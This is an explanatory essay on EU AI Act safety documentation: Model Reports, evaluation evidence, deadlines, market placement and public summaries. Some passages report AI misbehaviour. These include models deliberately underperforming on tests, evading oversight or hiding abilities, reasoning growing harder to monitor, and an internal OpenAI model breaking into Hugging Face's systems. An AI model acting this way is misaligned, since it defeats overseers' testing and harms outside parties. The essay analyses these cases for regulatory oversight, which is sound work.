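Under Measure 7.3, the company provides the evidence behind the justification. It describes how it identified the risks, what it assumed about how people would use the model, and the ways it thinks harm could occur. For each risk, it estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows the estimate to be a number or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

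The company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring and, where that applies, how the results compare with human performance. It must also explain how it tried to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it better prompts, more computing time or extra tools. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. Under the Code, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and they must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. The report then compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited.

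For each relevant evaluation, the report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use them to check whether the test resembles what the company says it measured and whether the scoring makes sense. Five samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of test runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in five samples is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. Officials would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the company to include any other test run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks.

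The report also covers the access, time and other resources that the evaluation teams had, so it should show if a company gave its testers only three days before a launch. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

The report must describe the company's safety mitigations and their limitations. For example, the Code notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company must also state which attackers its security aims to resist, how its protections achieve this, and why it has departed from any of the security measures the Code lists. The attackers it must consider include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The Code's glossary describes such a group as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on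 one operation. A company doesn't have to take these security measures for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

Under Measure 7.3, the company also gives a high-level description of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It explains how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans. The AI Office understands that such plans can change.

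### Outside evaluators and the wider risk landscape

Because companies have an interest in the results of their own tests, the Code also calls for testing by qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include in the Model Report any available reports from these evaluators and from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain how they chose the evaluators. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, and including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it.

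A company must justify using no outside evaluator. It can show that the model meets the "similarly safe or safer" test described below, or that the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it makes the definition of "qualified" very important. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop on this question.

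Measure 7.5 covers changes that could affect risks beyond a single model. For example, a company might discover a training method that greatly reduces the computing power needed for a given capability, or a way to train a large model across many scattered data centres. It might also find that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken a common method of monitoring. Such discoveries are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and many would never appear in a system card. The AI Office would also learn a lot from them about what other companies may soon be able to do, and perhaps whether a threshold based on computing power still makes sense.

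### Similarly safe models and small companies

A company can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. If the new model is similarly safe or safer, the company doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk, and some of its duties to update the report and publish a summary no longer apply. It must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The company must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Second, its scores on benchmarks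 of general and risk-specific capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from differences too small to increase the risk materially. Third, the company must know of no other difference that could increase the risk materially.

Suppose Brackwater, the invented company from the previous section, trains Heron 2, a larger model with 200 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts Heron 2 just above the threshold for systemic risk. Brackwater can't use the original Heron as the reference for Heron 2, because Heron 2 scores higher. It also can't use a rival's closed model, because it doesn't have that model's parameters or the details of its safeguards. It might be able to use a more capable open model, if the developer has documented it thoroughly.

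The rule therefore mainly helps large developers that release cheaper versions of their own flagship models, and smaller developers that can compare their models with a well-documented open one. It is sensible because a second full round of outside tests on a weaker version would use up scarce expertise, but it has two weaknesses. Models from before July 2025 can qualify as references without having gone through the Code's risk assessment. A company could also compare each release with the one before it, so that differences too small to count individually add up to a large one. The company's own assessment of each model should catch this, but outside evaluators might not see any of the intermediate models.

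If a reference model loses its status, for instance because a serious flaw comes to light, the company has six months to find another or complete all the work it had skipped.

Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, can put less detail in the Model Report, but only as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Headcount is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a start-up with 200 employees could train a very capable one. But if that start-up had a billion euros, it would struggle to argue that its size and capacity made a less detailed report necessary.

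### The supporting file

Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep records that the AI Office can request. These must describe in detail the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems (as far as the company knows), the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. The company must keep the records for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market.

The Code covers Section 2 of Annex XI mainly through this file, not the Model Report. The Transparency Chapter assigns Section 2 to Measure 10.1, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website that reproduces the Code's full text. The AI Office therefore sees the documents that the statute describes most directly only if it asks for them, though it receives the Model Report automatically under a voluntary code.

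The Model Report and the file overlap heavily, and a company could probably build most of the file from the report. The main difference is that the file goes into more detail, for example about the architecture, which the report describes only at a high level.

Signatories must also keep track of their processes and key decisions in managing systemic risk, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods. They don't have to keep this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks for it. This saves work, but an account compiled two years after a disputed launch may make the decision look more orderly than it was.

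### How a system card compares

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies have to give the AI Office. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a favorable case for testing this description, because it is one of the longest system cards and Anthropic has signed the Code.

The table below compares the card's chapters and their listed topics with Measures 7.1 to 7.5. "No chapter" means that no chapter is devoted to the subject, though the card is more than 200 pages long and may still mention it.

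| Measure | Item in the Model Report | In the card? | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Capabilities and tendencies | Covered | About 40 pages of capability scores and 49 on alignment |
| 7.1 | Architecture, training method and data | Partly | Less than a page on training data and process |
| 7.1 | Versions and their differences | Partly | One card for both Fable and Mythos |
| 7.1 | Past and expected use, including work on other models | Partly | Usage policy |
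| 7.1 | Model specification and system prompt | No chapter | |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | Partly | Judgements on weapons and misaligned behaviour, under Anthropic's own policy |
| 7.2 | Conditions that would overturn that judgement | No chapter | |
| 7.3 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Partly | Chemical and biological weapons |
| 7.3 | Loss of control | Covered | Evading oversight, hiding abilities, risk from misaligned behaviour |
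| 7.3 | Cyberattacks | Covered | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| 7.3 | Harmful manipulation | Partly | Elections and political bias |
| 7.3 | Five random samples from each relevant evaluation | No chapter | |
| 7.3 | Safety mitigations and their limitations | Covered | Tests of safeguards against harmful requests, cyber misuse and hijacked agents |
| 7.3 | Protection against theft of the model | No chapter | |
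| 7.3 | Plans for the next six months | No chapter | |
| 7.4 | Outside evaluators' reports | Partly | Information on outside testers; one tester's finding about the test environment |
| 7.5 | Changes to the wider risk landscape | No chapter | Tests of automated AI research come closest |

Campos's description fits the safety tests, which take up most of the card, but it fits the rest much less well. Six of the 17 items have no chapter, and a company might reasonably share some of those with a regulator in confidence but not with the public. A detailed account of its security could help a thief, and its plans for the next six months would interest competitors. Publishing random samples from tests on biological weapons could be dangerous. A company has less obvious reason to withhold an outline of the conditions that would overturn its safety judgement.

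The card also contains much that the Code doesn't require, such as 27 pages on the model's welfare. The items missing from the card don't show that Anthropic has broken its commitments, because it can give them to the AI Office in a separate document.

### Too much paperwork, or the wrong kind

According to DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*, model providers objected when the Code came out that it would be too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The Code does contain details that are not in Article 55, such as random samples, six-month plans and forecasts of risk tiers. But the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it would be difficult to show that they had done so without something like a Model Report.

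The European Commission argues that signing the Code involves less administrative work than proving compliance in other ways. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

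In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs said they had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon capture hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in the drafting. The chapter limits duplication. A company doesn't have to repeat assessments that are still valid, can refer to information it has already given the AI Office, and can cover closely related models in one report.

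This is a good answer for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which already test their models extensively, but a weaker one for a company like the imaginary Brackwater, whose Heron 2 only just crosses a threshold that the Commission has not moved. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code.

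Researchers disagree about how much the chapter adds to existing practice. CSET judged that it went "far beyond current industry practices". But the Oxford study *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft with companies' documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Both can be right, because passages in five companies' policies show that a measure is feasible, but not that all five carry it out or that other developers do anything similar.

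Another criticism is that companies can write a great deal without revealing the decisions that matter. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety depends on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena thinks providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and that a public taxonomy should make them visible without dictating what companies choose. This somewhat overstates the problem for signatories, who have to justify their definition of acceptable risk in the Framework and keep track of key decisions under Measure 10.1. But the Code has no specific item on why a company stopped testing when it did, so the AI Office would have to know to ask.

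GovAI, a research organisation, similarly says that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. GovAI also found that evaluations focus more on the public version of a model than on versions for trusted customers, which may pose different risks. Mythos is a model for trusted customers. Measure 7.1 requires companies to describe such differences between versions, but not in a standard format.

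The reports are hard to compare partly because the Code is flexible, so one company can report a probability and another the word "moderate". The drafters left room for better methods because the science of testing is still immature, and a rigid form might have kept poor tests in use for years. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could presumably recommend common baselines for the most important tests without amending the Code.

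## When EU safety documentation is due, and what counts as deployment

The AI Act requires a company to tell the Commission early that a very large model is coming, but it sets no deadline for handing over a safety report and doesn't require the Commission's approval before release. The deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report come from the Code of Practice, so they bind only signatories. Most of these deadlines depend on when the company places the model on the EU market, and it is sometimes unclear when or whether that happened.

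### What the Act requires, and when

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the 10^25 threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

A company should know long before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve chips months in advance. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* gives the same reason. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general capabilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider should keep counting during and after training, because later training adds to the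 total.

The notification is short. For Heron 2, its larger model, the invented company Brackwater would report an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate. The notification would contain no safety results, since the model might not exist yet.

Brackwater could also use the notification to argue that Heron 2 doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Under the guidelines, it would have to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission would consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and Heron 2 exceeds it by only 20 percent, so Brackwater would have a reasonable case. But it couldn't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, and a model that needs them still belongs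 in the class.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers this argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer. If the Commission agreed, Brackwater's extra duties would end on the day it was told of the decision. If Brackwater launched before then, it would have to comply in full.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can add the model to the class and fine the provider. The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold. In that case, the extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which could be long after launch.

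Under Article 53, as the European Commission reproduces it, a company must have its technical file ready by launch but can keep it in-house. Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's text, sets timing only for the duty to report serious incidents. Neither article mentions a launch-day submission.

The Act's closest equivalent to a pre-launch rule on safety testing is in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the Act should require providers to evaluate each model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". This covers when the company tests the model, but gives nobody outside the company a right to see the results by launch.

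The Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which in its view starts with the large pre-training run. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a provider, because a developer halfway through training hasn't placed anything on the market. The duty to notify clearly applies at that stage, because Article 52 covers models that have yet to reach the threshold, but it is less clear whether the other duties do. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission had promised to clarify how the obligations apply during development, and the final guidelines leave much of this unexplained. The uncertainty may not matter much for a model that the company intends to sell, because a company that only started assessing risks on launch day would be in breach almost at once,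 but it matters more for models that the company never sells.

Under these provisions, an AI developer that has met its duties can release a model without a licence, whereas a drug company has to wait for marketing authorisation. The Commission can reject a company's argument about classification, but Article 52 doesn't let it approve or reject a launch. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the company doesn't have to wait for officials to decide whether to use that power before releasing it.

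### What the Code adds

Signatories accept much firmer dates, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in several places. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, with no exception for urgent releases. It must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the steps.

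The company must confirm its Framework, in effect adopt it, by four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before launch, whichever comes first. If a company notified on 15 March and planned to launch on 5 April, the four weeks would end on 12 April, but it would have to confirm by 22 March, two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the Framework. A developer that has done this before will already have a Framework and only needs to make sure it is up to date and accounts for the new model.

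Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report "by the time" the company places the model on the market, so a report that arrives an hour before the launch is on time. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. It can share the report through a public link or a secure channel, and the European Commission has set up a platform called EU SEND for submitting documents to the Office.

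The company can also send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the company's justification for considering the risks acceptable (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It doesn't have to include the test results, the random samples, the description of safeguards or the outside evaluators' reports, so the Office may wait up to three weeks for most of the evidence behind the company's conclusion.

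The delay applies only to the document, so the company must still finish the risk assessment before launch. The extra time could be useful if, say, an outside evaluator is slow to finish a report. An official who suspects a company of using the three weeks to complete its tests would therefore have good reason to doubt its good faith.

### A timeline for one model

Suppose a signatory learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that the model it is training will pass 10^25 operations, and it plans to launch the model in the EU on Tuesday 1 June. These are its deadlines, ignoring public holidays.

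| Date in 2027 | What the company must have done | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Notified the Commission | Act, Article 52 |
| 12 April | Confirmed its Framework | Code, Measure 1.1 |
| 19 April | Given the AI Office access to the Framework | Code, Measure 1.4 |
| Before 1 June | Finished the full risk assessment | Code, Measure 1.2 |
| 1 June (launch) | Completed the technical file | Act, Article 53 |
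| 1 June (launch) | Given the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report if it uses the delay | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| 22 June | Given the AI Office the full Model Report, if it used the delay | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| December | Sent an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Code, Measure 7.6 |

The rule that the Framework must be ready two weeks before launch makes no difference here, because that deadline would be 18 May and the four weeks after notification end much sooner.

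The AI Office would know about the model 11 weeks before the launch and could read the Framework six weeks before it. It might not see any test results until 22 June, three weeks after the launch. The company could send everything earlier, and might do so if it wanted good relations with its regulator.

If the same company had not signed the Code, it wouldn't have to send a Model Report, and only the notification and the technical file would remain in the table. It would still have to assess and mitigate the risks under Article 55, and the Commission could ask how it had done so.

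### Keeping the report up to date

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for the release. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, and a new testing method that shows the old tests missed something. The signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update after it learns of those grounds.

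The rules are stricter for changes a company makes deliberately. Suppose the company in the timeline decides in September to let its model control a web browser, and this materially undermines the justification it gave in June. It must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the feature. But it has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access, and it can use the 15-day delay for updates too, so the Office could receive the updated report after the feature goes live.

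That is looser than the rule for a new model, so it matters what counts as new. The Commission's guidelines treat anything the provider develops from the same large pre-training run, before or after launch, as part of one model's lifecycle. If Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came from one pre-training run, the Commission would presumably regard 5.2 as a further stage of the same model, despite its new version number. This broad definition makes sense as a way to stop companies from splitting one model into many and documenting each one thinly. But it also means that a heavily retrained model, with abilities its predecessor lacked, might reach the public a few days before the regulator receives its report.

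For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances haven't changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Leading developers now often release a new version within a few months, so they will probably have to update their reports well before six months have passed. The six-month rule will matter more for a company that leaves a powerful model on sale and changes it gradually.

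Serious incidents have their own timetable, which starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the company must send a first report within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

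### What "placing on the market" covers

Most of these duties begin when a company first makes a model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Under the definitions quoted in the Commission's guidelines, a company does this when it supplies the model for others to use or distribute, even free of charge.

The definitions don't mention the public, a minimum number of users or a finished product. A model can be supplied as, for example, a software library, a download, a cloud service or an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model). But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission's examples require a case-by-case assessment.

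**Public release.** A company that opens its model to everyone in the EU has placed it on the market. Orrick observes that the final guidelines tie every example to the EU market, where earlier wording had been less consistent. So if a company launched a model in the United States in June and in the EU in September, its launch-day documents would not be due until September, three months after the US launch. A company that needs more time to meet its EU deadlines can therefore delay its EU release.

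A company can't avoid the rules by selling only an app. If it builds its own model into its own chatbot and sells access to the chatbot, the model also counts as being on the market under the Act's preamble. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this "a rather hidden but significant legal fiction".

**Selected partners.** In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. They were to use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes the programme. Most people would not call this a release.

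Under the Act, the answer depends on whether any of those organisations could use the model in the EU. If Anthropic, as part of its business, gave access to a bank in Frankfurt, it supplied the model for use on the EU market, even if the bank paid nothing and the public had no access. If every partner used the model outside the EU, Anthropic would not have placed it on the EU market by giving them access.

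Anthropic could perhaps argue that the limited release was still part of development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The argument would be convincing where an outside evaluator receives the model to test it. If that counted as a launch, outsiders could never test a model before it launched. But a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own systems is putting it to practical use, and any feedback it sends to the developer is a by-product.

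Restricted release can be a good safety measure, and the rules needn't discourage it. A company cautious enough to choose its first users one by one has presumably already tested the model and written down what it found. But it can't use limited access as a reason to delay the Model Report until everyone can use the model.

Companies sometimes call a model "experimental" or a "preview" when they first release it to the public. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, before the EU duties began. The word "experimental" doesn't appear in the Act's definitions, so if people in the EU can use the model and the company offers it as part of its business, the company places it on the market on the first day of that release.

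*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act describes the exclusion as covering models used before they reach the market "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The company might reply that it is collecting feedback for development, but a student who uses an experimental chatbot to write an essay has a different purpose. The company would have a better case if it invited a few hundred testers, told them what to try and switched the model off afterwards. Much ordinary industry practice falls between those two cases, and the definitions don't set a number of testers at which an experiment becomes a launch.

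If the experimental release was the launch, the Model Report was due then. The company might have to update the report by the time it removed the "experimental" label, but it couldn't count the original deadline from that date.

### Models that never leave the company

The hardest case is a model that only the company's own staff use. Under Recital 97, the obligations apply once a model is on the market, and the company appears not to have supplied this one to anyone, but later text in the same recital makes the position less simple.

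A model counts as being on the market if its provider integrates it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, so an internal coding assistant could qualify. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

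The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combined these sentences into a single test. A company can rely on the exception only if the process is purely internal and inessential, people's rights are not affected, and the model is not one with systemic risk. On this reading, a company that uses a systemic-risk model in its EU offices has placed it on the market and must produce all the documents. Under the narrower test in the FAQ that the Commission published with its 2025 guidelines, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects people's rights in the EU. The FAQ does not mention systemic risk at this point. Even under this narrower test, a model that writes much of the code for a company's products might well be essential to them.

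Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found at least four readings of the Act that could bring internal use within its scope. One covers developers, including foreign ones, that make an internal system available for their own use in the EU. Under that reading, an engineer using an unreleased model in Dublin could trigger the duties, though the same work in San Francisco might not. Apollo Research accepts that Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research and development, but it reads the exemption narrowly. On its reading, a model used both for research and for work on the company's billing software would not be exempt.

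There is also a reasonable case against including internal models. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the articles lack, and under the articles the duties apply only if the provider supplies the model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a tool to one's own employees would be an unusual form of supply. "Relevant obligations" could also mean only the obligations that already apply. Bird & Bird regrets that the guidelines quote the sentence on a provider's own systems without explaining its limits. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the guidelines acknowledge.

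The dispute gained some urgency in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the open-source AI company. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Starting from this incident, Andrš (2026) examines in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the Act covers such models, and warns that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that could build new versions of themselves without human help, because much of that work would happen inside companies.

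If the Act covered the OpenAI model, the company needed a technical file for it and should have assessed its systemic risks before the incident. OpenAI would also have had to report the model's part in the break-in without undue delay, or within five days under the Code's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Act didn't cover the model, those duties applied only to any models involved that were already on the market, and the model with the largest role needed no EU documentation.

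OpenAI might be able to use the exemption in Article 2(6), because the model is labelled a "research model". The break-in shows that an internal model can harm outsiders, which is a strong reason for a legislator to want such models covered. But it does not settle the matter, because breaking into a company's systems is not the same as supplying it with a model. If the intrusion affected the rights of people in the EU, OpenAI could no longer use the recital's exception for internal processes, but someone would still have to show that OpenAI had put the model into service in the EU.

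The argument for coverage seems strong when a company's EU offices use a systemic-risk model for everyday work, and weak when a small team outside the EU uses it only for experiments. Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory's Framework to take account of models the signatory is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The signatory's general rules for managing risk should therefore cover an internal model even if that model never requires a Model Report.

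Many internal models eventually become products. In those cases, keeping the model in-house only postpones the Model Report. The company can use the model for months, perhaps to help build the next one, before the report is due.

### Whether launch day is too late

Even when a company has clearly launched a model, the AI Office has little opportunity to review the evidence before the launch. A Model Report with everything the Code requires could be as long as Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. If the report arrives on the morning of the launch, officials can't read it properly, question the company or repeat a test before customers start to use the model.

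The European Commission responds that contact begins much earlier. In a statement about its new powers in August 2026, it said that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It also said that the AI Office had been receiving information from providers since 2025 and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission prefers to try these talks first and will use its formal powers where they are not enough.

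This is a partial answer. In the timeline above, the Office would have the Framework six weeks before the launch. It could ask which risk tier the company expects the model to reach, who will test it and which safeguards will be ready. These questions are especially useful while the company can still change its plans. But the notification contains a number and a method of calculation, and the Framework describes how the company assesses its models in general. Neither shows how this model performed. The company could share early results in the dialogues, but neither Article 52 nor the Code's reporting measures require it to hold those dialogues or show anyone a draft before launch.

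A much earlier deadline could have practical drawbacks. Developers adjust models until shortly before release, so a report written two months before might not match the released model. A long wait could also lead companies to launch later in Europe than elsewhere. The AI Office has tried to avoid this, and in the first year it offered to work closely with signatories so that they could place models on the EU market without delay.

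A short interval would avoid most of these problems. The Code already requires companies to finish the full risk assessment before launch. Companies that use the delay must also have an interim report ready soon after the assessment ends. They could presumably send a draft of that report two weeks before launch, when the Framework must also be in place, and correct it if the model changed. Officials still couldn't veto the release, but they would have time to ask about an obvious gap.

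The timing matters more for models that anyone can download. If customers reach a model through the company's own servers, the company can add a safeguard or cut off access the day after an official finds a problem. If the model is downloadable, thousands of people may have copies by then, and an order to withdraw it would not delete them. Recital 112 says early notification is especially important for open-source models because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. However, the notification covers only how much computation the model needs, so the safety evidence for a downloadable model can still arrive too late to act on.

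## What the public may see, and what companies publish

Signatories to the Code of Practice must give their Model Reports to the AI Office, but the public has no right to read them. The Code requires a public summary only in some cases, and the AI Act doesn't require a public safety report. The training content summary is the only document the Act requires every provider to publish. Outsiders therefore learn about the safety of advanced models mostly from system cards.

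### When a signatory must publish a summary

Measure 10.2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's safety chapter, requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company may therefore not need to publish a summary, and if it does, it can leave out anything not needed for that purpose. The measure doesn't specify who judges what is necessary. In practice the company will decide first, and the AI Office can object afterwards.

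Suppose Brackwater, an invented company, finds that its model Heron 2 reliably refuses dangerous requests only while a particular filter is on. Some firms that build on Heron 2 may want to switch the filter off to save money, and Brackwater can't warn those that use the model through resellers. Publishing the finding would clearly help mitigate a risk.

If the tests had found nothing unusual, Brackwater could argue that publishing the results would add nothing because the AI Office already had them. A critic could reply that outsiders often notice what a company missed, so publication helps to assess the risks of almost any model. The Code partly supports the critic, because signatories accept that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But if publication were nearly always necessary, the drafters would have had little reason to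 include the condition.

A published summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security mitigations. It doesn't have to include the random samples, the plans for the next six months or the conditions that would overturn the company's judgement. The company can also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Alternatively, it could publish the full report and send the AI Office the link.

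The Model Report is due by launch, but Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for a summary, which could appear months later. Readers who find no summary on launch day can't tell whether the company thinks one is unnecessary, hasn't finished it or has broken its commitment.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If Brackwater released Heron 2 Mini, a cheaper version with lower scores on every relevant test, it could probably keep the whole report on Mini private. It might still have to publish a summary of its Framework, because the exemption for Frameworks applies only if all of a company's models are similarly safe or safer. If Heron 2 also qualified, by comparison with a more capable open model, Brackwater wouldn't have to publish anything under Measure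 10.2. That would change if the reference model later lost its status and Brackwater couldn't find another.

Measure 10.2 doesn't say whether a model must be similarly safe for every risk the company has identified before the company is excused from publishing. Companies compare models one risk at a time, so a model could be similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The rule that lets companies skip six-monthly updates does require the model to qualify for every risk. That is also the more plausible reading of Measure 10.2, since it would be odd to excuse a company from publishing its results on biological weapons just because its model was no better than an older one at hacking. A company that wanted to publish little could still argue that qualifying for one risk is enough.

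### What officials must keep confidential

According to the Code's recitals, Article 78 of the Act will govern how the AI Office treats what signatories send it. That article requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain and to protect trade secrets, source code and public security, among other things. An official who reads a Model Report therefore can't pass a company's trade secrets to a journalist or a competitor.

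Article 78 restricts the people who receive the information but not the company that wrote it, so a company that keeps its Model Report private has usually chosen to do so.

If a company published a reassuring summary of a worrying report, the AI Office could compare the two and press the company to correct the summary, but confidentiality might prevent it from showing the public what was missing. An employee who noticed the difference could report it to the authorities. One of the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who do this. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wanted more protection, and in their statement they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

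They also expected companies' submissions to give the AI Office information that nobody else had, and urged it to use that information in international discussions while respecting trade secrets and keeping security risks in mind. Other governments might therefore benefit from the reports without reading them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Mowshowitz published a long review of their system card two days later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has the same date.

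The table below compares the two releases, though its length figures come from slightly older cards. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' consent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Newest flagship models | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
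| Release | 9 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| System card | Public by 11 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Length of an earlier card from 2026 | 319 pages (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June) | More than 70 pages (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Outside testers named | METR and AISI | AISI and Apollo Research, in the GPT-6 Astra card |

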